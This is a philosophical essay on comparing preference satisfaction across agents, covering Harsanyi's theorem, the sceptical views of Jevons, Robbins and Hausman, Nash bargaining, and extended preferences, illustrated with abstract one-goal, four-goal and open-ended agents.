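# Comparing Preference Satisfaction Across Agents with One Goal, Many Goals or Open-Ended Goals

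## Why one agent's preferences have no natural exchange rate with another's

Interpersonal comparison of utility is the problem of comparing how well one agent's preferences are satisfied with how well another's are. Economists face it whenever a policy helps some people and harms others, and philosophers face it in any ethical view that treats satisfying preferences as good in itself. An agent here is anything that has preferences and can act on them. The usual example is a person, but the mathematics does not require agents to be people.

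Two agents' preferences have to be compared only when they conflict. Anyone who gives weight to both agents then has to judge which has more at stake. A complete description of what each agent prefers, including every choice each would make, is not enough to make that judgement, because of how preferences are turned into numbers.

### How gambles turn preferences into numbers

An agent prefers A to B when A is more desirable by the agent's own standards. A and B can be outcomes, meaning ways the world might turn out, or gambles, which attach probabilities to several outcomes. A utility function represents these preferences by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.

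Numbers that reflect only an agent's order of preference are nearly useless for judging gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble ranks higher. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble then ranks higher.

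Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used an agent's choices between gambles to measure the spacing between the options it ranks. Suppose Ann prefers A to B and B to C, and can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise. She takes the gamble when A is almost sure, and B when C is almost sure. At some probability in between she is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of A is 75%. If we set C at 0 and A at 1, the gamble is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, and since Ann is indifferent, B must also be worth 0.75. The step from C up to B is therefore three times the step from B up to A, and that ratio is a real feature of Ann's preferences.

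The 0 and the 1 are not. Multiply everything by ten, so that A is 10, B is 7.5 and C is 0. The gamble now averages 7.5, and Ann is still indifferent. Add 3 to each of those numbers and both sides come to 10.5. Any change of this kind, multiplying by a positive number and then adding a constant, leaves every choice Ann would ever make exactly where it was. Other changes don't. Square the original numbers and B drops to about 0.56 while the gamble stays at 0.75, so the new list would have Ann jumping at a gamble that in fact leaves her cold. What gambles pin down, then, is a utility function up to its zero point and its unit. (This works only for agents whose preferences are orderly. They must be able to rank any two options, must not go round in circles, and must satisfy some further conditions on gambles.)

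Even if Ben has the same preferences as Ann over A, B, C and every gamble among them, we can't infer that they have the same amount at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann might find A a dream come true and C a living hell, while Ben finds A merely bad and C slightly worse, yet they would always make the same choices. The same problem arises for agents with different tastes. As MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, if all we have is utility functions, it makes no sense to say that one person's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as another person's preference for beer over vodka.

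Multiplying everyone's utilities by ten keeps gains and losses in the same proportions across people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares this to switching from centimetres to inches. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and leaving Ben's alone makes her wishes count ten times as much in any total, even though the new numbers describe her preferences just as accurately. Anyone can compare the lengths of two tables by laying the same ruler against both, but for utilities, as R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa put it in 1957, there seems to be no "outside thing" for both people to measure. A normalization rule supplies the missing exchange rate by picking one utility function for each agent.

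### Who is better off, and who gains more

Comparing utilities can mean comparing levels, to find who is better off, or comparing differences, to find who would gain more. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008), an encyclopedia entry by the economist John Harsanyi, starts with the example of choosing which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. If a common scale existed, the concert might raise a cheerful friend from 80 to 90 and a miserable friend from 30 to 32. The cheerful friend is better off both before and after, and she also gains more, by 10 to 2. Someone who wants the ticket to do the most good would give it to her, while someone who gives priority to the worst off would give it to the miserable friend.

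Moral theories differ in which of these comparisons they require. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's utility, so it only requires comparing differences in utility between people, while John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, if stated in terms of utility, only requires comparing levels. But Harsanyi shows that for agents whose utilities come from gambles, being able to compare levels makes it possible to compare differences too. Suppose Ann in one situation is exactly as well off as Ben in another, and there is a second such match at a higher level. Then Ann's gain in moving from her first situation to her second equals Ben's gain in moving between his. Gambles already relate every other difference in Ann's life to her gain, and every other difference in Ben's life to his, so all their differences can be compared.

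Conflicts between preferences need differences. Let outcome x suit Ann and outcome y suit Ben. On a view that adds their utilities, x is better just when

u_Ann(x) − u_Ann(y) > u_Ben(y) − u_Ben(x),

that is, when Ann gains more from x than Ben loses by it. Add a constant to either person's numbers and it cancels. The zero points can stay arbitrary; the units cannot. This holds as long as the same agents exist whichever outcome comes about. If the choice also settles who will exist, zero starts to matter, since one then has to say whether adding a given life raises the total at all.

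### Harsanyi's theorem and its missing weights

Adding utilities, rather than, say, multiplying them, is itself an assumption. The best-known justification for it is the aggregation theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves sets out the theorem's three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each individual's ranking of gambles obeys expected utility theory, meaning that the individual ranks them by their average utility, as Ann does. Second, the overall, or social, ranking obeys it too. Third, the social ranking respects unanimity: if no one ranks one gamble below another, neither does society, and if in addition someone ranks it higher, so does society. It follows that society ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with every weight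 positive.

Harsanyi's conditions lead to a weighted sum because they require two ways of valuing a gamble for society to agree. One combines the individuals' utilities within each outcome and then averages over the chances. The other averages each individual's utility over the chances and then combines the results. Multiplying utilities fails this test. If a coin toss gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails, multiplying first gives 0 for either outcome, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives each of them 0.5, and the product is 0.25. A weighted sum gives the same value in either order, and given enough variety in the outcomes, no other rule does so for every gamble.

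The theorem does not supply the weights, which can determine which option ranks highest. Suppose Carl ranks the options in the opposite order from Ann, preferring C to B to A, and is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C. On a scale from 0 to 1, Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.75 and 0, and Carl's are 0, 0.5 and 1. Let Ann's weight be 1 and Carl's be w. Then A scores 1, B scores 0.75 + 0.5w, and C scores w. A ranks highest if w is below 0.5, the compromise B if w is between 0.5 and 1.5, and C if w is above 1.5. All of these social rankings satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

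Requiring equal weights doesn't help, because anyone is free to multiply Carl's numbers by ten, and equal weights then give C. Greaves notes that, for the same reason, one can always write the result as an unweighted sum by multiplying each individual's numbers by that individual's weight, which doesn't show whether the individuals count equally. Greaves concludes that Harsanyi reached weighted utilitarianism at most.

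Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, reached a related conclusion from the opposite assumption, that a true, fully comparable measure of everyone's utility exists. They found that Harsanyi's conditions don't force society to add up that measure, even with the further condition that everyone counts alike. Society may instead add up a stretched or squashed version of it. To get the plain sum, they had to restrict the information available to whoever does the ranking, and they regarded this restriction as arbitrary.

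*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) treats any small shift of probability that every individual welcomes as a possible common unit. Ann and Carl disagree about nearly everything, but both are pleased if some probability moves to B from a suitable mixture of A and C. If 70% of the shifted probability comes from A and 30% from C, Ann gains 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05 per unit shifted and Carl gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. For that shift to count as the same amount of good for each, Carl's weight must be a quarter of Ann's, and A wins. If 55% comes from A and 45% from C, Ann gains 0.2 and Carl gains 0.05, so Carl's weight must be four times Ann's, and C wins. Their preferences give no reason to use one shift as the unit rather than the other, so they leave the weights open.

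Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utility drawn from gambles may not measure how well someone's life is going. Ann's indifference at 75% might reflect caution about risk as much as the worth of B to her, and her numbers could be stretched unevenly and still rank risk-free outcomes in the same order. Greaves replies that "well-being" never picked out one exact quantity before decision theory, so there was no truer measure for Harsanyi to miss. The objection is weaker against a view that gives weight to preferences as such, since gambles are at least evidence of how strongly an agent prefers things. It still has some force, because an agent's willingness to gamble could fail to match the strength of their desires.

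### What a common scale is for

The choice of weights depends on the purpose of the scale. Writers on the subject have had three different purposes in mind and have not always said which.

One way to understand a common scale for two people's preferences is as a statement of fact. Harsanyi believed that there are facts about how people's utilities compare, and that people grasp them, imperfectly, all the time. People's tastes differ because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew the psychological laws involved, we could use a single function to work out any person's utility from their circumstances and psychological make-up. Nobody knows these laws, so everyone guesses, and guesses worst about people from very different backgrounds. Harsanyi argued that these judgements can be mistaken and still be meaningful. On this view, a rule that gives Ann and Ben equal stakes is wrong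 if Ann feels everything ten times as intensely as Ben.

Another aim is to treat the agents fairly, however strong their preferences really are. The rule of one person, one vote is still fair when some voters care more than others. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord look for a scale based on what they call the principle of equal say. The main candidates are range normalization, which gives every agent the same gap between best and worst outcome, and variance normalization, which gives every agent's utilities the same variance. Fairness alone doesn't determine which rule to use. Sen pointed out that setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 looks even-handed, but so does setting the worst at 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. Under the second rule, Ann's best outcome gets about 0.57 and Carl's about 0.67, so Carl has the larger stake merely because he thinks less of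 the compromise.

The scale may instead be a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how the values compare. *Statistical normalization methods* mentions a government weighing a development programme that would improve people's lives and damage the environment. The two values may have no common measure, but the government must still decide, and a normalization lets it do so while giving each value equal consideration. Caradonna and Raines are close to this position. They make no claim about anyone's felt satisfaction, and ask only when a planner can consistently treat different people's gains as amounts of one thing. If no change would please everybody, no common unit of this kind exists.

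People with these aims would respond differently if it emerged that Ann's feelings really are ten times as strong as Ben's. Someone trying to get the facts right would have to abandon an equal-stakes rule, while someone trying to be fair could justifiably keep it. People who had adopted the rule as a convention would have some reason to reconsider it, because they adopted it on the grounds that there was no fact about whose feelings were stronger.

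### Three agents

Ann, Ben and Carl have different tastes, but their preferences have much the same structure. Comparison is harder between agents whose preferences differ in structure, and the examples from here on are three imaginary agents of this kind.

The one-goal agent wants a single thing, which either happens or doesn't. Its choices between gambles show only which of these two outcomes it prefers, so any two numbers can represent its preferences as long as success gets the larger one.

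The four-goal agent wants four separate things equally. Each adds the same amount whichever of the others it gets, so its outcomes can be numbered from 0 to 4 by counting the goals it achieves. This means it is indifferent between achieving two goals for certain and an even chance of achieving all four or none.

The open-ended agent wants as many units of something as possible, and each further unit matters to it as much as the one before. It is indifferent between ten units for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of twenty and a 50% chance of none. It has no best outcome, because there could always be one more unit.

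If each yes-or-no goal has an independent 50% chance of being met, the four-goal agent faces sixteen equally likely combinations. It gets all four goals in one combination, none in another, and exactly two in six. The open-ended agent has no such default, so someone has to specify how many units are possible and how likely each number is.

Numbering the four-goal agent's outcomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 describes its preferences as well as numbering them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. So even if its utilities run from 0 to 4 and the one-goal agent's run from 0 to 1, it doesn't follow that the four-goal agent has four times as much at stake. That conclusion assumes that a goal is worth the same to both agents, which is the question the comparison is meant to answer.

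It is also unclear at first what it would mean for one of these agents to have more weight. It could mean a larger total stake, the gap between the agent's best and worst outcomes on the common scale. It could mean more weight per goal. These can point in opposite directions. Suppose some scale gave the four-goal agent three times the one-goal agent's total stake. Each of its goals would then count only three-quarters as much as the other agent's single goal. (A status multiplier, a factor for the kind of being an agent is, would be a further matter, separate from how strongly it prefers anything.)

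More weight can also mean more influence over what gets chosen, and influence depends on which choices come up. On the scale just imagined, the one-goal agent's goal outweighs any one of the other agent's four goals, 1 to 0.75, but any two of them together outweigh it, 1.5 to 1. If the four goals always come up one at a time, the four-goal agent loses every conflict with the one-goal agent, even though its total stake is three times as large.

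## The view that preferences of different agents cannot be compared

Many economists have concluded that there is no exchange rate between two people's preferences. William Stanley Jevons gave the classic argument in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), in a passage reprinted in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability of Utility* (Narens and Luce, 1983). For all anyone knows, Jevons wrote, one mind may be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if it is more sensitive to everything in the same proportion, nobody could ever find out. He concluded that "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". For example, if all of Ann's feelings were a thousand times stronger, she would still turn down the gamble when the chance of A is 74% and take it at 76%.

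Lionel Robbins made this the orthodox view among economists. He argued in 1932 that introspection cannot show A what is in B's mind, or B what is in A's, and concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) quotes this alongside Kenneth Arrow's statement that such comparisons have no meaning. Robbins did not want people to stop making such comparisons. In a passage reproduced on the commentary site Mises Wire, he asks only that economists state their assumptions, for example by saying that if people have equal capacity for satisfaction, then social welfare has increased.

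Robbins also thought these comparisons were value judgements. Ng, in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, argues that they are subjective judgements of fact, since someone can accept that a policy helps Ann more than it hurts Carl and still oppose it, for instance because they care more about the worst off. Osborne, in *Interpersonal Comparisons* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1978), agrees that comparisons purport to state facts but denies that there are any such facts.

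Osborne's reasoning helps to explain Luce and Raiffa's remark that no "outside thing" exists for both people to measure. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can be calibrated against each other because anyone can put both in the same bucket of water. Ann's and Ben's utility scales can't be calibrated this way, because each measures outcomes by the standard of one person's preferences, whereas a thermometer measures a property of the person. Osborne thinks a better analogy is a scale of temperature and a scale of intelligence. Both apply to the same people, and someone could make both run from 0 to 1, but that would not tell us whether Smith is hotter than he is clever.

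Osborne's argument goes further than that of Jevons, who allowed that one mind might really be more sensitive than another. List calls a comparison underdetermined when the evidence fits several answers, and indeterminate when there is also no fact about which answer is right. Jevons's argument supports calling comparisons between minds underdetermined, while Osborne's supports calling them indeterminate.

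Luce himself later proposed a partial exception in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people* (Luce, 2010), which considers how people value two things received together. Some people value the pair at more or less than the sum of its parts, in a way that gives their utility scale a natural unit, and Luce suggests matching people by that unit. People whose values add up have no such unit. Neither does the open-ended agent, because it values twenty units exactly twice as much as ten.

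### "We do it every day"

People compare preferences all the time, which is the obvious objection to this view. Rossi (2006), in *Two platitudes about interpersonal comparisons*, discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive, while his sister Eve is indifferent to the chowder and mildly likes tomato soup. They agree to have the chowder because both think his preference is stronger than hers.

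Sceptics have two answers. One, from Osborne, is that everyday comparisons are figures of speech. If we give Jones a ballet ticket because he "likes ballet more than Smith does", we only need to know that ballet ranks high among the things Jones would like to receive and lower among the things Smith would. Each of those facts concerns one person. This account works well for gifts, since the giver can make it up to Smith next week, but less well for Adam and Eve, who have one can to open and must decide whose preference should give way.

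Narens and Luce answer that two people can come to agree on every comparison even if no fact makes those comparisons correct. Suppose Ann decides to count Ben's utilities at twice the numbers he gives them, and tells him every comparison that follows. If Ben accepts these comparisons, he has to count Ann's utilities at half the numbers she gives them, and the two never disagree about who cares more. If Ann had multiplied by five instead, they would have agreed just as completely, but on different answers.

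The economist I. M. D. Little thought this sort of doubt went too far. When we call a man habitually miserable, we mean that he is more miserable than most people, and we judge this from how he looks, talks and behaves. Anyone who accepts behaviour as evidence that other people have minds should also accept it as evidence of how those minds compare. This is a good reply to Robbins, but it concerns moods, and a person can be cheerful while their preferences go unsatisfied.

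### Hausman's argument

*The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Hausman, 1995) criticizes the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, which holds that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they want it, whatever they feel about it. Hausman argues that this theory replaces the problem of knowing what other people feel with a worse one, though one might hope to avoid such problems because preferences show up in choices.

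The argument has three premises. The first is that if welfare is preference satisfaction, the only way to compare it between people is the zero-one rule, which sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. The second is that this rule gives unacceptable comparisons. The third is that a theory of welfare must provide acceptable comparisons, because benevolence and justice require them. Together, the premises imply that welfare is not preference satisfaction.

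Hausman spends most of his effort on the first premise. He takes literally the economists' slogan that utility only represents preference, so a utility number records only where an outcome stands in one agent's ranking. Suppose first that people have only rankings, with no information about spacing. If Jill is third from the top of her list and Ira is tenth from the top of his, this doesn't make Jill better satisfied. The count depends on how finely the options are divided and how many each person has thought of, and once the lists include gambles, there are infinitely many places above and below any option in the middle. The only positions we can compare across people are the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. Imagining having Ira's preferences and then Jill's doesn't help, because we would still need a measure of which set is better satisfied. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on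 interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports that several newer models also fail to compare the strengths of different people's preferences.

An agent's choices between gambles show how far apart outcomes are on its preference scale, but Hausman argues that this helps us compare agents only if each scale has a top and a bottom. We can then express an outcome's position as a fraction of the scale. Outcome B, for example, is three-quarters of the way up Ann's scale and halfway up Carl's. The open-ended agent's scale has no top, so no fraction can describe how well satisfied it is, whether it has ten units or ten million.

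This still leaves the question of why the ends should match, since Jill's worst outcome might be worse than Ira's. Hausman replies that anyone who thinks so has brought in some idea of utility besides the satisfaction of preferences. At the bottom of both rankings no preference is satisfied to any extent, so neither person can be less satisfied than the other. Suppose that Jill is at the bottom of her own ranking, then acquires Ira's preferences and is at the bottom of those. Her preferences are satisfied to no extent either before or after the change. If the two bottoms differed, her welfare would have changed even though the extent of her satisfaction had not. Hausman's argument doesn't appeal to fairness, although other defenders of the zero-one rule have.

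The second premise is easier to defend. Because the scale covers everything a person has conceived of, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than people who aren't. In another case, from Sevilla's *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (2009), two men each get their best option, but one is depressed. If only choices matter, the two are equally well off, and even an observer who could read minds and see the depression would have to agree.

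Weintraub (1996), in a critical note on Hausman's article, replied that Hausman's arguments for the first premise fail. Other rules certainly exist, including the two already mentioned, which give each person's utilities the same total or the same variance. Hausman can say that neither follows from the bare idea of preference satisfaction. But his own rule follows from it only if "extent" means the share of what someone wants that they get. It could also mean an amount, which would depend on both how strong the preferences are and how far they are met. Rossi notes that the same choices are consistent with one person wanting their best option ten times as intensely as another wants theirs. If preferences don't have a strength of that kind, Hausman is right about the zero-one rule. If they do, the rule may be wrong, and we can't tell from choices whether it is.

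Weintraub also argued that the third premise, if correct, would undermine other plausible accounts of the good. Jevons's problem was originally about feelings, so a theory that identifies welfare with pleasure may also be unable to provide the comparisons. Someone can also hold that satisfying preferences matters without holding that it makes anyone better off. On that view, the depressed man who got what he wanted is no counterexample, because his preferences were satisfied and his depression is a further misfortune.

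### Safety, suffering and partial comparisons

Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives an example that seems to refute scepticism about interpersonal comparisons. Zara and her family and friends are safe, healthy and comfortable, while Juan and his family and friends are suffering in a concentration camp, so surely Zara is better off than Juan.

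Hardly anyone would deny that Zara, who is safe, is better off than Juan, who is in a camp, but sceptics can question whether this judgement compares preference satisfaction. Suppose Juan wants only for his daughter to have escaped, and she has, while Zara wants only a career that she will never have. Juan is doing better if we count satisfied preferences, but most people would still say that Zara is better off. This suggests, as Hausman argued about everyday comparisons in general, that they are not comparing preference satisfaction. A sceptic of Jevons's kind can add that Juan's and Zara's own preferences show only that each would rather be safe than in the camp. To compare the two of them, we have to assume that people are broadly alike. List thinks that such assumptions can be reasonable without being empirical, and that comparisons are therefore possible.

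Pivato's model ranks pairs, each made up of a psychology and a set of physical circumstances, but leaves many of them unranked against each other. It has two axioms. First, when two pairs share a psychology, the ranking follows that person's own preferences. Second, for any two people and any state of the first, the second has some state that is at least as good and some state that is at least as bad, though these may have to be extreme. Pivato leaves open whether the unranked pairs have a true order that nobody knows or no order at all.

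Even rough comparisons between people can settle many choices, an idea Sen proposed in 1970. In the example of Ann and Carl, if Ann's weight is 1, option B is best when Carl's weight is between 0.5 and 1.5, and A is best when it is lower. If we know only that Carl's weight is between 0.6 and 1.4, we can still conclude that B is best. If we know only that it is between 0.3 and 1.4, we can conclude that B is better than C, but we can't rank A and B.

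Rough comparisons among humans have a basis in shared needs, such as food, sleep and safety. Pivato adds that people already compare somewhat different minds when they remember being teenagers, or choose an education that will change what they want. The one-goal agent has neither these needs nor a comparable past. Pivato's model covers only human psychologies, and his second axiom becomes much stronger if we apply it to agents with a few sharply defined outcomes.

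Applied to the one-goal agent and the four-goal agent, the assumption requires the one-goal agent to have some state at least as good as the four-goal agent's achieving all four goals. Success is the one-goal agent's best state, so success must be at least as good as achieving all four goals. The four-goal agent must likewise have some state at least as good as the one-goal agent's success, so achieving all four goals, its best state, must be at least as good as success. The two best states must therefore be equally good, and by the same reasoning so must the two worst. The assumption seemed harmless for Zara and Juan, but here it requires the equalities that Hausman's critics dispute.

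The axiom can't hold for the open-ended agent. It would require some number of units to be at least as good as the one-goal agent's success, and that success to be at least as good as that number plus one. But the open-ended agent prefers the larger number, so the ranking would contradict itself. Without the axiom, we have only each agent's own ranking and whatever range of exchange rates someone can defend on other grounds. Shared needs can't provide those grounds for agents that don't share any.

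### Choosing without comparing

Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, shares the view that rational ethics would have little or no content if nobody could compare utilities. A sceptic can still recommend an option that is better for some agents and worse for none, because this requires no exchange rate between their utilities. Pivato describes Robbins as holding that economists may recommend unanimous improvements and that the remaining choices are political.

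Two agents in conflict can sometimes create such improvements by trading. The four-goal agent can give up one goal in return for help with two others. The one-goal agent has less to offer, since all it can give up is some of its chance of success. But several deals may each be better for both agents than no deal, and the agents will disagree about which to choose.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing between such deals. For each deal, take each agent's gain over what it would get with no agreement, and multiply the two gains together. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the largest product. Suppose that the one-goal and four-goal agents can agree on either of two options, X and Y:

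| | One-goal agent's chance of success | Four-goal agent's goals achieved |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20% | 1 |
| Option X | 100% | 2 |
| Option Y | 50% | 4 |

If the one-goal agent's utility is its chance of success and the four-goal agent's is the number of goals it achieves, the gains under X are 0.8 and 1, with a product of 0.8. The gains under Y are 0.3 and 3, with a product of 0.9. The rule selects Y because its product is larger.

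If we multiply all of the one-goal agent's utilities by ten, the products become 8 and 9, and Y still wins. Rescaling one agent's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so it can't change their order, and a constant added to an agent's utilities cancels when we calculate the gains. But rescaling can change which option has the larger sum of utilities. Y beats X by 4.5 to 3 on the original numbers, and X beats Y by 12 to 9 after the rescaling.

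Nash's theory also lets the agents agree to draw lots between X and Y. The product is then largest when X has a 45% chance, and rescaling doesn't change that figure either. The gains are 0.525 for the one-goal agent and 2.1 for the four-goal agent. These gains give a kind of exchange rate, because if we divide each agent's utilities by its gain, so that both gains equal 1, the same deal also gives the largest total. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, similarly thought that bargaining makes differences in utility comparable because the parties have to decide how badly they want things. But this exchange rate comes from the bargain itself, and would be different in another bargain between the same agents.

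In particular, it depends on what each agent could get without an agreement. Suppose the one-goal agent could get a 40% chance of success on its own. The product for X is now 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the product for Y is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so X wins, even though neither agent's preferences have changed.

Threats have the same effect. With the original 20%, suppose the one-goal agent can prevent the four-goal agent from achieving any goals unless they agree. Without agreement, the four-goal agent then achieves no goals instead of one, so the products become 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for X and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Y. The rule now selects X, so the threat reduces the four-goal agent's result from four goals to two. If a third party is deciding between agents that will never negotiate, it isn't clear what "no agreement" would mean. The third party has to choose a starting point for each agent, and that choice can determine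 the outcome in cases like this one.

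## Comparing through imagined lives, mental features or a common unit

An exchange rate that comes from bargaining changes whenever the bargain does, so anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether Ann or Carl has more at stake needs another basis for comparison. Harsanyi tried to base the comparison on how a person would rank being Ann against being Carl. Other writers look for a mental feature that both people have, such as how strongly a desire holds their attention or the smallest change they can notice. Caradonna and Raines look for a change in the world that gives everyone the same gain. Each method needs the agents to have something in common, and it isn't obvious that the one-goal agent and the four-goal agent have it.

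### Ranking lives

*Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) describes Harsanyi's method, in which an observer imagines that she doesn't know which person in society she will be. She faces one lottery over outcomes and another over identities, so she has to compare being one person in one situation with being someone else in another. Harsanyi assumed that when she imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's preferences, an assumption he called the principle of acceptance. He also assumed that she ranks gambles by their average utility. If she has an equal chance of being anyone, she then ranks policies by the average of everyone's utilities. These utilities are on one scale because they all come from her own ranking of gambles.

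Suppose the observer thinks that being Ann with C, Ann's worst outcome, is as bad as being Carl with A, his worst. She is also indifferent between being Carl with his best outcome and a gamble with an 80% chance of being Ann with A and a 20% chance of being Ann with C. Carl's scale is 0.8 times as long as Ann's, so his weight is 0.8. The compromise B scores 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.15, against 1 for A and 0.8 for C. If another observer is indifferent when the chance of being Ann with A is 40%, Carl's weight is 0.4, and A scores 1 against 0.95 for B.

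Philosophers call preferences of this kind extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, ask whether extended preferences can rescue the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. They assume that some comparisons between people are true, for example that a donor who gives up $5 for a mosquito net loses far less than a child can expect to gain from it.

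It isn't clear at first that anyone can have an extended preference. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, and Makena supposedly prefers being Makena and eating meat to being Laurence and eating fish. But Makena knows that she and Laurence are different people, so a preference about a world where she is Laurence would concern something impossible. Matthew Adler, who has also used extended preferences, suggests that she merely believes one life is better than the other. Greaves and Lederman reply that the comparison would then no longer rest on preferences.

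Their own solution draws on a story by the philosopher John Perry, who knew that someone in the supermarket was spilling sugar before he realized it was him. His new belief was about who he was, and people can have preferences about that too. They can have these preferences without doubting who they are, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that she won't recover.

Extended preferences would settle every comparison if everyone had the same ones, and Harsanyi thought that fundamentally they do. If one person would rather live adventurously with a taste for adventure and another would rather live quietly with a taste for quiet, he thought the descriptions of those lives were incomplete. He expected everyone to agree once the descriptions included the causes of each taste. Greaves and Lederman reject this with an example adapted from John Broome. Olga cares more about intellectual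 achievement than money, while Neil cares more about money. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a banker with a banker's values, and Neil would rather be the banker. Explaining what caused each set of values doesn't remove the disagreement, because Olga still judges both lives by her own values.

If people disagree, a theory has to combine their extended preferences somehow, and the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer outcome W to outcome Z for themselves, but everyone would rather be Ann in Z than Ben in W, and would rather be Ben in Z than Ann in W. A preference theory has to respect what each person wants for their own life, and it would be strange for it to overrule a ranking that everyone shares. It must therefore rank Ann in W above Ann in Z, Ann in Z above Ben in W, Ben in W above Ben in Z, and Ben in Z above Ann in W.

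The circle can arise only if Ann and Ben disagree about each other's lives. Ben would rather have W, but Ann would rather be Ben in Z than Ben in W. The principle of acceptance rules this out by requiring everyone to rank the versions of Ben's life as Ben does. Greaves and Lederman argue that ordinary rationality doesn't require this agreement. For example, Olga might think so little of a banker's values that, if she had to have them, she would want them frustrated.

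A defender of the method can respond in several ways, and Greaves and Lederman find all of them costly:

- If Olga is rational, the principle of acceptance is false, and the comparisons no longer fit the preference theory.
- Perhaps fully informed people know which lives are better, and rational people never prefer against what they know. The principle then holds, but whenever two rational people disagree about a pair of lives, neither life can be better than the other. In a country of millions, someone will disagree about nearly every pair. If one rational person regards education as a bane, nobody's life can be better than another person's merely for having more of it.
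- Perhaps rational people never disagree about such things. In that case Robert's rational preferences depend on Sarah's even if he has no interest in her, since he can't count as rational without agreeing with her. The theory also becomes circular, because one life is better when rational people prefer it, and people are rational only if they prefer the better life.

They conclude that preference theorists should stop basing comparisons on extended preferences. An observer who judges lives by her own values avoids the argument, but her exchange rate then reflects those values and will differ from other observers' rates.

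The difficulty is worse when one of the lives belongs to the one-goal agent. Suppose it wants only for a certain lighthouse to stay lit. It would then rather be anyone in a world where the lighthouse is lit than anyone in a world where it is dark. So it would rather be the four-goal agent with no goals achieved and the lighthouse lit than with all four achieved and the lighthouse dark. The four-goal agent wants the opposite for itself, so the one-goal agent's ranking violates the principle of acceptance even more clearly than Olga's does. Greaves and Lederman count only self-interested preferences, but excluding the one-goal agent's wish about the lighthouse would leave it with no preferences.

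A human observer could rank both lives, but she might think a life with only one aim is poor even when the aim succeeds, much as Olga looks down on banking. The principle of acceptance doesn't help much. It requires her to rank success above failure for the one-goal agent, and four goals above three, three above two, and so on for the other. She can still treat the one-goal agent's success as equal to achieving either one of the four goals or all of them, and both choices are faithful to the two agents' preferences.

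We could also combine the rankings of everyone concerned. But then creating a thousand more agents that care only about the lighthouse could change the exchange rate between the first two, even if those two kept the same preferences.

### What strength of desire might consist in

Greaves and Lederman mention two alternatives. One is to derive comparisons from the structure of each agent's preferences, as Hausman's zero-one rule does. The other is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare across people. This second idea would be more useful if we knew what that strength consists in, which may depend on the kind of desire.

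At least four different things can make an outcome matter to someone:

- **Feelings:** an outcome can be pleasant or unpleasant.
- **Felt desires:** people feel hunger, craving, fear or attraction.
- **Judgements:** someone can believe that one thing is better than another.
- **Choices:** someone picks one thing over another, or would if they could.

Craving, enjoyment and judgement can differ within a single person. An addict may crave a drug, no longer enjoy it, and believe that it would be better to stop. If we measured the addict's judgement by the strength of the craving, we would wrongly conclude that the addict thought it better to continue.

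Felt desires are the most promising basis for a common measure because they draw attention. Hunger makes people notice food, and severe pain is hard to ignore. We could say that a desire is stronger the more it pulls attention towards its object, or the harder it is to turn attention elsewhere. We can compare Ann and Ben this way only if both have attention and we decide how to measure it.

Suppose the one-goal agent gives all its attention to its goal and the four-goal agent divides its attention equally among four. If we measure attention as a share of what each agent has, the single goal counts as much as the other four together. If we measure it as an amount, and the four-goal agent has four times as much, each of the five goals counts the same. It's unclear whether attention comes in amounts comparable across minds. Even if it does, a mind that has more attention because it takes in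 more sights and sounds may not want anything more intensely.

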